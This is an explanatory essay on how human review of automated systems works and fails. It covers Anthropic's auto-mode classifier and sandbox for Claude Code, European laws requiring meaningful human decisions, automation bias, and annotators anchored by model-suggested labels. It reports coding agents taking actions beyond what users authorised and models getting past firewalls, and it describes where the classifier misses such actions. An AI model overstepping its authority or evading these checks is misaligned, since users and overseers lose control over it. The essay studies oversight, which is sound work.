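If manual approval stops about one dangerous command in seven, even a mediocre automated classifier would be an improvement, and its accuracy doesn't decline over the day. Many users had also stopped reviewing commands altogether. In the quarter of sessions that start with permission prompts switched off, there is no human review for the classifier to replace.

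According to Anthropic's March article, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could make a bad action sound reasonable. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

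Users might also make better decisions if they see fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and argues that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some. Suppose a day's work includes 500 commands, ten of them dangerous. A user who reviews all 500 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones will stop one every two days. If a filter instead sends the user only 20 commands, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the user catches half of those eight, they will stop four a day. The 5% comes from the late-session results in Anthropic's experiment. The 50% is an assumption, although Hossain and colleagues measured a catch rate of 45% when half the requests were bad.

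Another way to ask fewer questions is to restrict what the agent can do. A sandbox is a closed-off area where a program can work without touching the rest of the computer. Anthropic added one to Claude Code that blocked network access by default and allowed changes only inside the user's workspace. Permission prompts then fell by 84%. In an August 2026 blog post responding to Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that automated review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that the classifier had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because the most advanced models had been so good at getting through firewalls when their instructions seemed to come from a credible source.

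Experienced users had already moved away from approving each step. Anthropic's usage data show that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Auto mode, which also does away with step-by-step approval, has since become the default for interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Some actions still trigger a prompt, including any that the user has set to always require one.

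### Objections to handing over the decision

The classifier performs much worse when it's unclear how much the user has authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Even among those the classifier examined, the miss rate was 70.3%. The study was a stress test, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, and it had no human reviewers for comparison. But it shows that the 89% catch rate for clearly dangerous commands can't be applied to ambiguous ones.

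Anthropic had found a milder version of the same weakness. Its classifier missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes might not cover overwriting the code's shared history. The user knows best what they authorised, which is an argument for asking them when consent is in doubt.

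But asking people less often doesn't guarantee better answers. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, and for most categories they chose to have the assistant ask them each time. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. Participants took only about 11 minutes on average, which left little time for fatigue, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a full working day. Yan also added people to the third group after the random assignment, which weakens that comparison. Still, nothing in these results suggests that people who get fewer requests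 examine each one more closely.

Some companies using auto mode let agents work unattended and have engineers review the finished code, but reviewers can miss defects at that stage too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study in which 36 participants checked work done by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed hidden defects. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Reviewing finished code also comes too late to stop an agent from running a harmful command, such as one that deletes a database.

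Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. It wrote in March that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its current documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. The experiment doesn't conflict with this advice, because it measured how testers behaved during a long series of prompts, not how well a person can review a single change they know to be important. But it doesn't support the advice either, because a user who switches to manual mode for sensitive work gets the same kind of prompt that most testers approved.

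A better approval prompt could help. Hossain and colleagues showed another group of 20 volunteers the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of its consequences linked to the earlier steps. The share of bad requests approved fell from 55% to 24%. The share of harmless requests rejected rose from 8% to 14%, but J still increased from 0.37 to 0.62. Most of the improvement came from showing the relevant facts, since a plain chronological log of them reduced bad approvals to 32.5%. Organising the facts reduced bad approvals further, but that difference could be due to chance.

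The median decision took 33 seconds, about twice as long as with the conventional prompt, because the extra information took time to read. A developer could spend that long on a few risky changes, but 300 routine commands would take more than two and a half hours at that pace.

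## Laws that require a human decision: when does review count?

How European law treats a decision about someone, such as a loan or a dismissal, often depends on whether a human took part in it, though no law makes a developer approve a coding agent's commands one by one. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone. The UK rewrote its version of that rule in 2025, and the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Applying any of these three laws requires some way to tell a real reviewer from a nominal one.

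### Why Article 22 rewards a nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it covers decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person significantly. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treats this right as a prohibition in principle. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, this means that nobody has to invoke it.

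Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

Article 22's protections depend on the word "solely", which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes as a long-standing concern. The article applies if a bank's software refuses a loan and nobody looks at the case. But if an employee confirms the refusal, the bank can argue that a person made the decision, and that neither the prohibition nor the rights attached to its exceptions apply.

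If an employee's mere presence were enough to free the bank from Article 22, the bank could have each file reviewed for ten seconds instead of ten minutes. One employee could then confirm 2,880 refusals in an eight-hour day instead of 48, at a sixtieth of the cost per refusal.

### How regulators and courts assess the reviewer

In guidelines revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automatically generated profile without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

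In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that employees then investigated. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. For example, it hadn't established what qualifications they had. The court expected Uber to explain the review process because Uber knew how it worked. This matters because dismissed drivers can't see the reviewers' training records or how long each case took them.

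The leading case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to pay what they owe. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the score worked.

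An insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference if the staff nearly always followed the score. That is a reasonable reading, but as Verfassungsblog points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how the staff worked; it didn't investigate this itself. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU then sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption permitted the scoring.

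The Dutch judges examined what the reviewers did, while the CJEU relied on how often the outcome followed the score. The CJEU's kind of evidence is easier to collect, but like an approval rate, it doesn't show how carefully staff reviewed each case. A bank that refuses 97% of applicants with low scores would probably fall under Article 22 even if its staff had studied every file.

This mistake is safer for the applicant, because a bank with careful staff takes on some extra duties but nobody loses protection. The EDPS is similarly cautious about agreement rates in its report on human oversight. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers exercised independent judgment.

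### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses token review by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations specifying when involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful, but the Act itself doesn't set a minimum review time or an error rate.

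The Act also relaxes the old prohibition. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The change weakens the incentive to hire a nominal reviewer, because a lender can now automate openly. Some incentive remains, because these safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

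The European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, member states had left the change out of a draft compromise. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported in mid-July that the package was still before the Council and Parliament.

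### Article 14 and the duty to be aware of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including some used in education and criminal proceedings. It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names.

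The duty falls on the provider, but many causes of automation bias are outside the provider's control. A company that sells a hiring tool designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer that uses the tool (the "deployer" in the Act) decides how many applications each recruiter must check in a day. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers must also address the causes they control.

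If providers respond to the duty only by adding a warning, it will probably do little, since a person can know about a risk and still approve almost everything. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents involving coding agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Laux and Ruschemeier say a warning should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

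The duty would be hard to enforce because a single approval rarely shows that the overseer was biased, and re-running the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to overseers or check the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps could expose a case as extreme as Cigna's, where one doctor's workload allowed less than ten seconds per denial. They would be much less useful against a reviewer who opens each file for five minutes and then always agrees with the system.

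Sometimes it isn't clear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which a hiring tool's provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably consider the shortlist fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios, so a court would struggle to decide whether the overseer showed automation bias or disagreed with the provider.

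Because Article 14 names only automation bias, providers may design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many outputs. That could raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, leaving discrimination (J) no higher than before. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

### What applies in late 2026

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates, which depend on the type of system.

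| Rule | What it requires of human review | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | More than token involvement, if the decision is not to count as solely automated | In force; amendment still pending in July 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement, taking account of profiling | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for listed uses such as education | Effective oversight by people who can remain aware of automation bias | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
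| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in regulated products | The same | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The amending regulation does not change the wording of Article 14, but it lets the Commission limit the oversight requirements for some regulated products where other EU law offers equivalent protection. Companies must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

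Another provision, which may matter more, exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including units sold later. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

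### What these rules assume about people

A reviewer with authority, competence and access to the file may still approve everything. The EDPS report lists assumptions that make human oversight seem more reliable than it is, though it doesn't interpret the law.

The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously if their staff rely heavily on its recommendations, even when a person has the final say. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements. In 2017, for example, Durham police in England introduced HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool.

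Overseers also sometimes lack the power to act on what they find. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Those advisers would have had a J near zero however good their judgment was.

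Explanations of a system's output don't always help reviewers. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with recommendations from a machine-learning system. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An organisation that adds explanations to show that its review is meaningful could therefore make the review worse.

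In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine's work. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her conclusion is too strong when checking an answer is easier than producing it, such as confirming that a letter contains the correct sum. It fits better when the overseer has no independent way to judge the output, as with many credit scores.

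The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the overseer must be able to intervene, have the relevant information, have real authority to override the system and intend to reduce the risk. The European guidelines include many of the same points. The four conditions are necessary, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could reject any command they saw, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous ones.

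### Can a hollow reviewer be worse than no reviewer?

A reviewer who catches almost nothing might seem harmless. The argument against this view has four premises.

1. The reviewer's presence allows an organisation to deploy a system that it otherwise couldn't or wouldn't deploy.
2. Other people check the system less because they expect the reviewer to catch its errors.
3. When the system causes harm, the reviewer takes the blame, so the people who could fix the system have less reason to do so.
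4. The reviewer catches too few errors to make up for these effects.

If the premises hold, adding the reviewer increases the harm. But without the reviewer, the organisation might either run the system unsupervised or not use it at all. The first premise applies only if the organisation would not have used the system, while the second and third apply in both cases.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore legitimise the use of flawed algorithms without fixing the flaws. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it.

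The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

Defenders of human oversight give broader reasons for requiring it. *Better together* connects oversight with non-discrimination, accountability and empathy, and researchers at HIIG, a German internet research institute, consider human judgment indispensable in ambiguous lending cases. These are good reasons to want a real reviewer, but a hollow one provides none of these benefits. A better reply to Green is that the algorithm may be better than the process it replaced. In that case, allowing its use does good even if the reviewer adds nothing.

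Under Article 22, a hollow reviewer can leave an applicant worse off than no reviewer would. When a bank makes an automated decision under the contract exception, the applicant can demand human intervention and contest the result. The applicant loses those rights if the presence of a nominal reviewer convinces everyone that a person decided, although discrimination law and ordinary complaint procedures still apply. Rulings like the one against Uber can restore the rights, but only if someone brings a case.

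The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect thorough testing if they expect a person to catch the defects. A commentator in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement of how much less organisations test when they add a reviewer.

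The effect also depends on people overestimating the reviewer. A company that knows its reviewers catch only one error in seven has good reason to keep its other checks. Anthropic responded to a low catch rate like this by giving more of the work to an automated classifier. The second premise is therefore strongest when nobody has measured the catch rate.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone, in Elish's words as quoted by the EDPS, "protects the integrity of the technological system", while the nearest human operator bears the consequences.

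In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US crash investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time and that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure she watched the road. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a long, uneventful monitoring task, which people do badly.

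Blame doesn't always fall on the reviewer. Cigna's patients sued the company, not the doctors who signed their denials. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, the EDPS says many employees processed notices without proper review because managers put volume ahead of accuracy. A royal commission later criticized ministers and senior officials most harshly. The CJEU placed responsibility on SCHUFA, which had tried to pass it to the banks.

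Accountability can also improve review. Someone who has to sign a decision may examine it more carefully, and an investigator has a named person to question. But accountability helps only if the reviewer has the time and authority to refuse. The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides could have been held responsible for classifications they could not change.

Even a poor reviewer stops some errors, but people may drop other checks because the reviewer is there. Let c be the share of bad outputs the reviewer catches, and r the share the dropped checks would have caught. Replacing those checks with the reviewer changes the share that gets through from 1 − r to 1 − c, which makes things worse when r is greater than c.

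If a reviewer catches 13.6% of bad outputs, as Anthropic's testers did, the dropped checks would need to have removed more than that. Ordinary testing before release could easily do so. At the 60% catch rate that Yan measured in one group, the dropped checks would need to have removed more than 60%, and the argument is far less convincing. If people drop no checks, r is zero and any catch is a gain. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, ignores good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects and assumes that the organisation would have used the system with or without review.

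The argument is strongest when a reviewer catches very few errors but others believe the reviewer is effective. It doesn't show that human review is generally harmful, but it gives regulators a reason to ask for evidence of what reviewers catch before accepting their presence as a safeguard.

### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

European laws rely on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether it does so. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

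The researchers had 528 members of the public play job and loan applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out those two characteristics, which reduced accuracy from about 92% to 84.5%.

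Each professional then chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on the performance of one applicant they had chosen.

The warning made no detectable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI but became a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair AI didn't reduce the existing nationality bias.

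Participants often overrode the AI, so this wasn't the usual kind of automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine. Participants partly used their freedom to choose applicants who matched their own preferences, and their overrides didn't distinguish the discriminatory system from the fair one.

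The study compares two systems, so it doesn't measure how often people catch individual discriminatory recommendations. The two kinds of model must often have preferred the same applicant, which would make it harder to detect any difference in how people responded to the two. The payments also rewarded picking high performers rather than fairness, and participants earned only about €4 to €6 on average. Real recruiters face legal and professional consequences that could make them more careful. However, the 13 participants the researchers interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

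The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. The experiment also shows a limit of the "draws strongly" test. A bank whose staff departed from the AI's recommendations as often as the participants did could plausibly argue that its decisions weren't solely automated and that Article 22 therefore didn't apply, even though the AI had biased the staff's choices against women.

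## Annotators who review labels suggested by a model

Annotators, the people who label examples for training and testing AI models, often review labels suggested by a model instead of labelling from scratch. They confirm or correct each suggestion, and the developer can then describe the dataset as human-labelled, even if the annotators changed none of the labels. Later models then learn from the labels that annotators approved.

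The practice is older than large language models. In 1993 the builders of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences marked up with their grammar, concluded that correcting a program's output was faster than annotating from scratch and gave better, more consistent results. Projects for German, French, Arabic and many other languages then adopted the method, according to *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016).

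Researchers now also use language models to suggest labels. For *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled remarks from tutoring sessions, and two people confirmed or replaced every label. The resulting labels served as the study's gold standard, the reference answers treated as correct. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) tried hiding the model's labels from its two annotators. The annotators agreed with the model only slightly less often, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels.

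### What annotators did with GPT-4's suggestions

A larger experiment found that suggestions changed the labels a great deal. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. The workers mainly annotated 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. They decided which of 20 labels applied to each quote, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends. Five people annotated each quote in each version of the task, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

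The control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels proposed by OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three forms:

- a list of "suggested tags" below the quote
- the same list, with a note that the tags came from AI
- highlighting on the suggested labels in the answer form

Schroeder and colleagues then calculated what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators had also applied.

| Annotators who applied the label | Control group | Groups that saw suggestions |
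|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous support was highest, at 38%, when the labels were already highlighted. Even when people were told that the suggestions came from AI, most still adopted at least 81% of the labels.

The evidence doesn't favour carelessness as an explanation. Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would speed people up, but annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent an average of 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 seconds in the control group. Some of the extra time probably went on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were, but the annotators were no faster.

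They also did no worse on comprehension checks. Each annotator's batch contained two test questions, and the overall failure rate was 11.6%, with no significant difference between groups. The checks were easy because they used quotes that nearly everyone in a trial run had labeled the same way. They could catch annotators who weren't reading, but not those who read an ambiguous quote and deferred to the suggestion.

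Anchoring can therefore distort labels even when annotators work conscientiously. Suppose a speaker says she waited to see how her neighbours got on before having the vaccine. An annotator without suggestions might not think of this as basing a decision on data, but one who sees that label suggested may reread the quote, find that the label more or less fits, and accept it. Annotators with suggestions also reported understanding the task better and being more confident in their answers.

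The annotators weren't approving everything. For an average of 62% to 72% of the suggested labels, at least one of the five annotators declined to apply the label. Their catch rate and J can't be calculated from this experiment because it had no independent record of which suggestions were wrong.

### How the same model scored 0.47 and 0.79

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with labels from human annotators. If the annotators have already seen the model's labels, the comparison is partly circular.

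The usual score for this kind of task is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's uses that the model found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high, and its maximum is 1.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the control group's majority labels and 0.79 when measured against the labels of annotators who had read its suggestions as a list. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose by a similar amount, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the reference labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

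The label "Basing decisions on data" shows how this happens. Without suggestions, the majority applied it to four of the 200 quotes. With GPT-4's suggestions, they applied it to 19, and GPT-4's F1 for the label rose from 0.36 to 0.81. If both scores cover the same quotes, GPT-4 must have used the label 18 times, because no other whole number fits these figures.

| "Basing decisions on data" | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
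|---|---|---|
| Quotes GPT-4 labelled | 18 | 18 |
| Quotes the majority labelled | 4 | 19 |
| Quotes both labelled | 4 | 15 |
| Precision | 22% | 83% |
| Recall | 100% | 79% |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 appears to use the label more than four times too often when compared with the unassisted labels, but about as often as people do when compared with the assisted ones. Most of the improvement comes from 11 quotes that GPT-4 had labelled all along and that the majority labelled only with assistance.

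A developer who saw a score of 0.81 might decide that the model no longer needed checking, whereas 0.36 would have been a reason to keep people involved. The change would also mislead anyone studying the conversations themselves. Of the three personal motives on the list, basing decisions on data was the least common in the control group, but among annotators who saw suggestions, it tied for second with wanting to get back to normal.

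Suggestions can determine which of two models appears better. Berzak and colleagues tested this with five trained students and two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each of 360 sentences, one student corrected another student's annotation, and two others each corrected the output of one parser. The students weren't told where the annotations came from. The scores below give the percentage of words for which the parser identified both the word it depends on and the type of relation.

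| Reference made by correcting | Score of the Turbo parser | Score of the RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| A student's annotation | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| The Turbo parser's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| The RBG parser's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored almost the same on the reference that started from a person's work, but each clearly outscored the other on the reference that started from its own output. Each also scored higher on the reference that started from the other parser's output than on the human one, probably because the two parsers' outputs had some patterns in common. Testing a model on labels that started from a different model's suggestions therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

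### Why agreement between annotators can mislead

Dataset builders often use agreement between annotators as evidence of quality. If five people working separately chose the same label, it is less likely to be one person's mistake or whim. But this argument depends on the annotators being independent, and those who saw the same suggestion from a model may agree because of it. The worked example in the next section treats independence formally.

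When annotators correct a model's suggestions, their agreement can rise without any clear gain in accuracy. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four annotators marked up the grammar of some Czech texts from scratch and corrected a parser's output on others. When they had no other help, their agreement on grammatical relations was 0.96 from scratch and 0.99 with the parser, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their accuracy was 94.5% from scratch and 95.0% with the parser, a difference well within the margin of error.

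A majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that the model's suggestion led most annotators to make. Voting works well when annotators make different mistakes, because the majority outvotes each one.

### The effort of disagreeing

Confirming a suggestion usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean finding the right answer. In their experiment on emissions figures, Beck and colleagues tested whether this difference affects what people approve. They asked each of the 2,784 participants to check one figure in each of ten tables. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

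The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

Having to supply the correct value made people reject fewer figures. They missed more errors, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to supply values, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics.

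The requirement may even have improved discrimination slightly. The results cover the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones. If the catch rate fell by x percentage points and the false rejection rate by y, accuracy changed by (3y − 4x) / 7 points. Accuracy therefore holds steady only if y is a third larger than x, in which case J rises by y − x. For example, if the catch rate fell by three points and accuracy did not change, the false rejection rate fell by four points and J rose by one.

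One explanation is that people became more reluctant to reject anything. Another is that some of them searched for the correct value and found that the AI's figure was right. Either way, requiring a correction is a problem mainly where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as it might in a dataset that nobody will check again. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that a rejection creates no extra work for the first group.

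Neither of the other two changes made much difference. People who had just seen three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors than people who had seen three correct ones. The bonus didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small and only a tenth of participants could win it. Or many participants may already have been trying their best. They spent an average of about 55 seconds on a table whether they answered correctly or not.

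Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Some of them had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. The more sceptical half caught more errors than the more favourable half and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The difference in errors caught remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people could explain the difference. Still, it is a reason for caution when a company's own AI enthusiasts check its models' labels.

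Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors about the reporting rules, so the errors that survived review weren't a random sample. Suppose a model produces 100 garbled numbers and 100 rule errors. At these catch rates, 18 garbled numbers and 69 rule errors would remain, and rule errors would rise from half of all errors to 79%. The approved labels would then contain few garbled numbers but many consistent misreadings of the rules, which a later model trained on them could learn as if they were correct.

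Lack of knowledge also caused false rejections. One correct figure, from BlackBerry's report, looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% of participants accepted it. Asking people to be more suspicious of AI would have lowered that share further.

### Could the suggestions be improving the labels?

When annotators adopt a model's suggestions, they may be correcting their own oversights. The online workers in the New York experiment showed only low to moderate agreement in a trial without AI, and the count of four for "Basing decisions on data" may have been too low. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling in several languages, found that a model caught examples people had overlooked during routine work. For most labels, people were right about nearly everything they marked, but they often found only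 about half of what they should have. The cases were chosen largely because people and the model disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how much people miss in general, but they do show that labels made without AI aren't necessarily better.

The Czech project is good evidence that a model's suggestions help in a task with clear rules. Annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The reference wasn't fully independent, because the people who wrote the guidelines built it from the same annotations, half of which had started from the parser's output. But they compared all four versions of each text and resolved the differences, so a parser error could enter the reference unnoticed only if both people working from scratch had made the same mistake. Trained annotators and a parser that was right about nine times in ten probably contributed a lot to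 this result.

Blind comparison gave a less favourable result for English. In the experiment by Berzak and colleagues, a fifth student, who hadn't worked on the sentence, ranked the competing annotations without knowing their origin. Where the references differed, these judges preferred the one that began with a person's work in 57% to 64% of cases. The preference was much stronger, at 74% to 85%, when a student had approved something that only one of the parsers proposed. When both parsers had proposed it, the judges were much closer to evenly split. Reviewers' approvals were therefore least reliable for errors specific to one parser, which are the errors a reviewer should remove.

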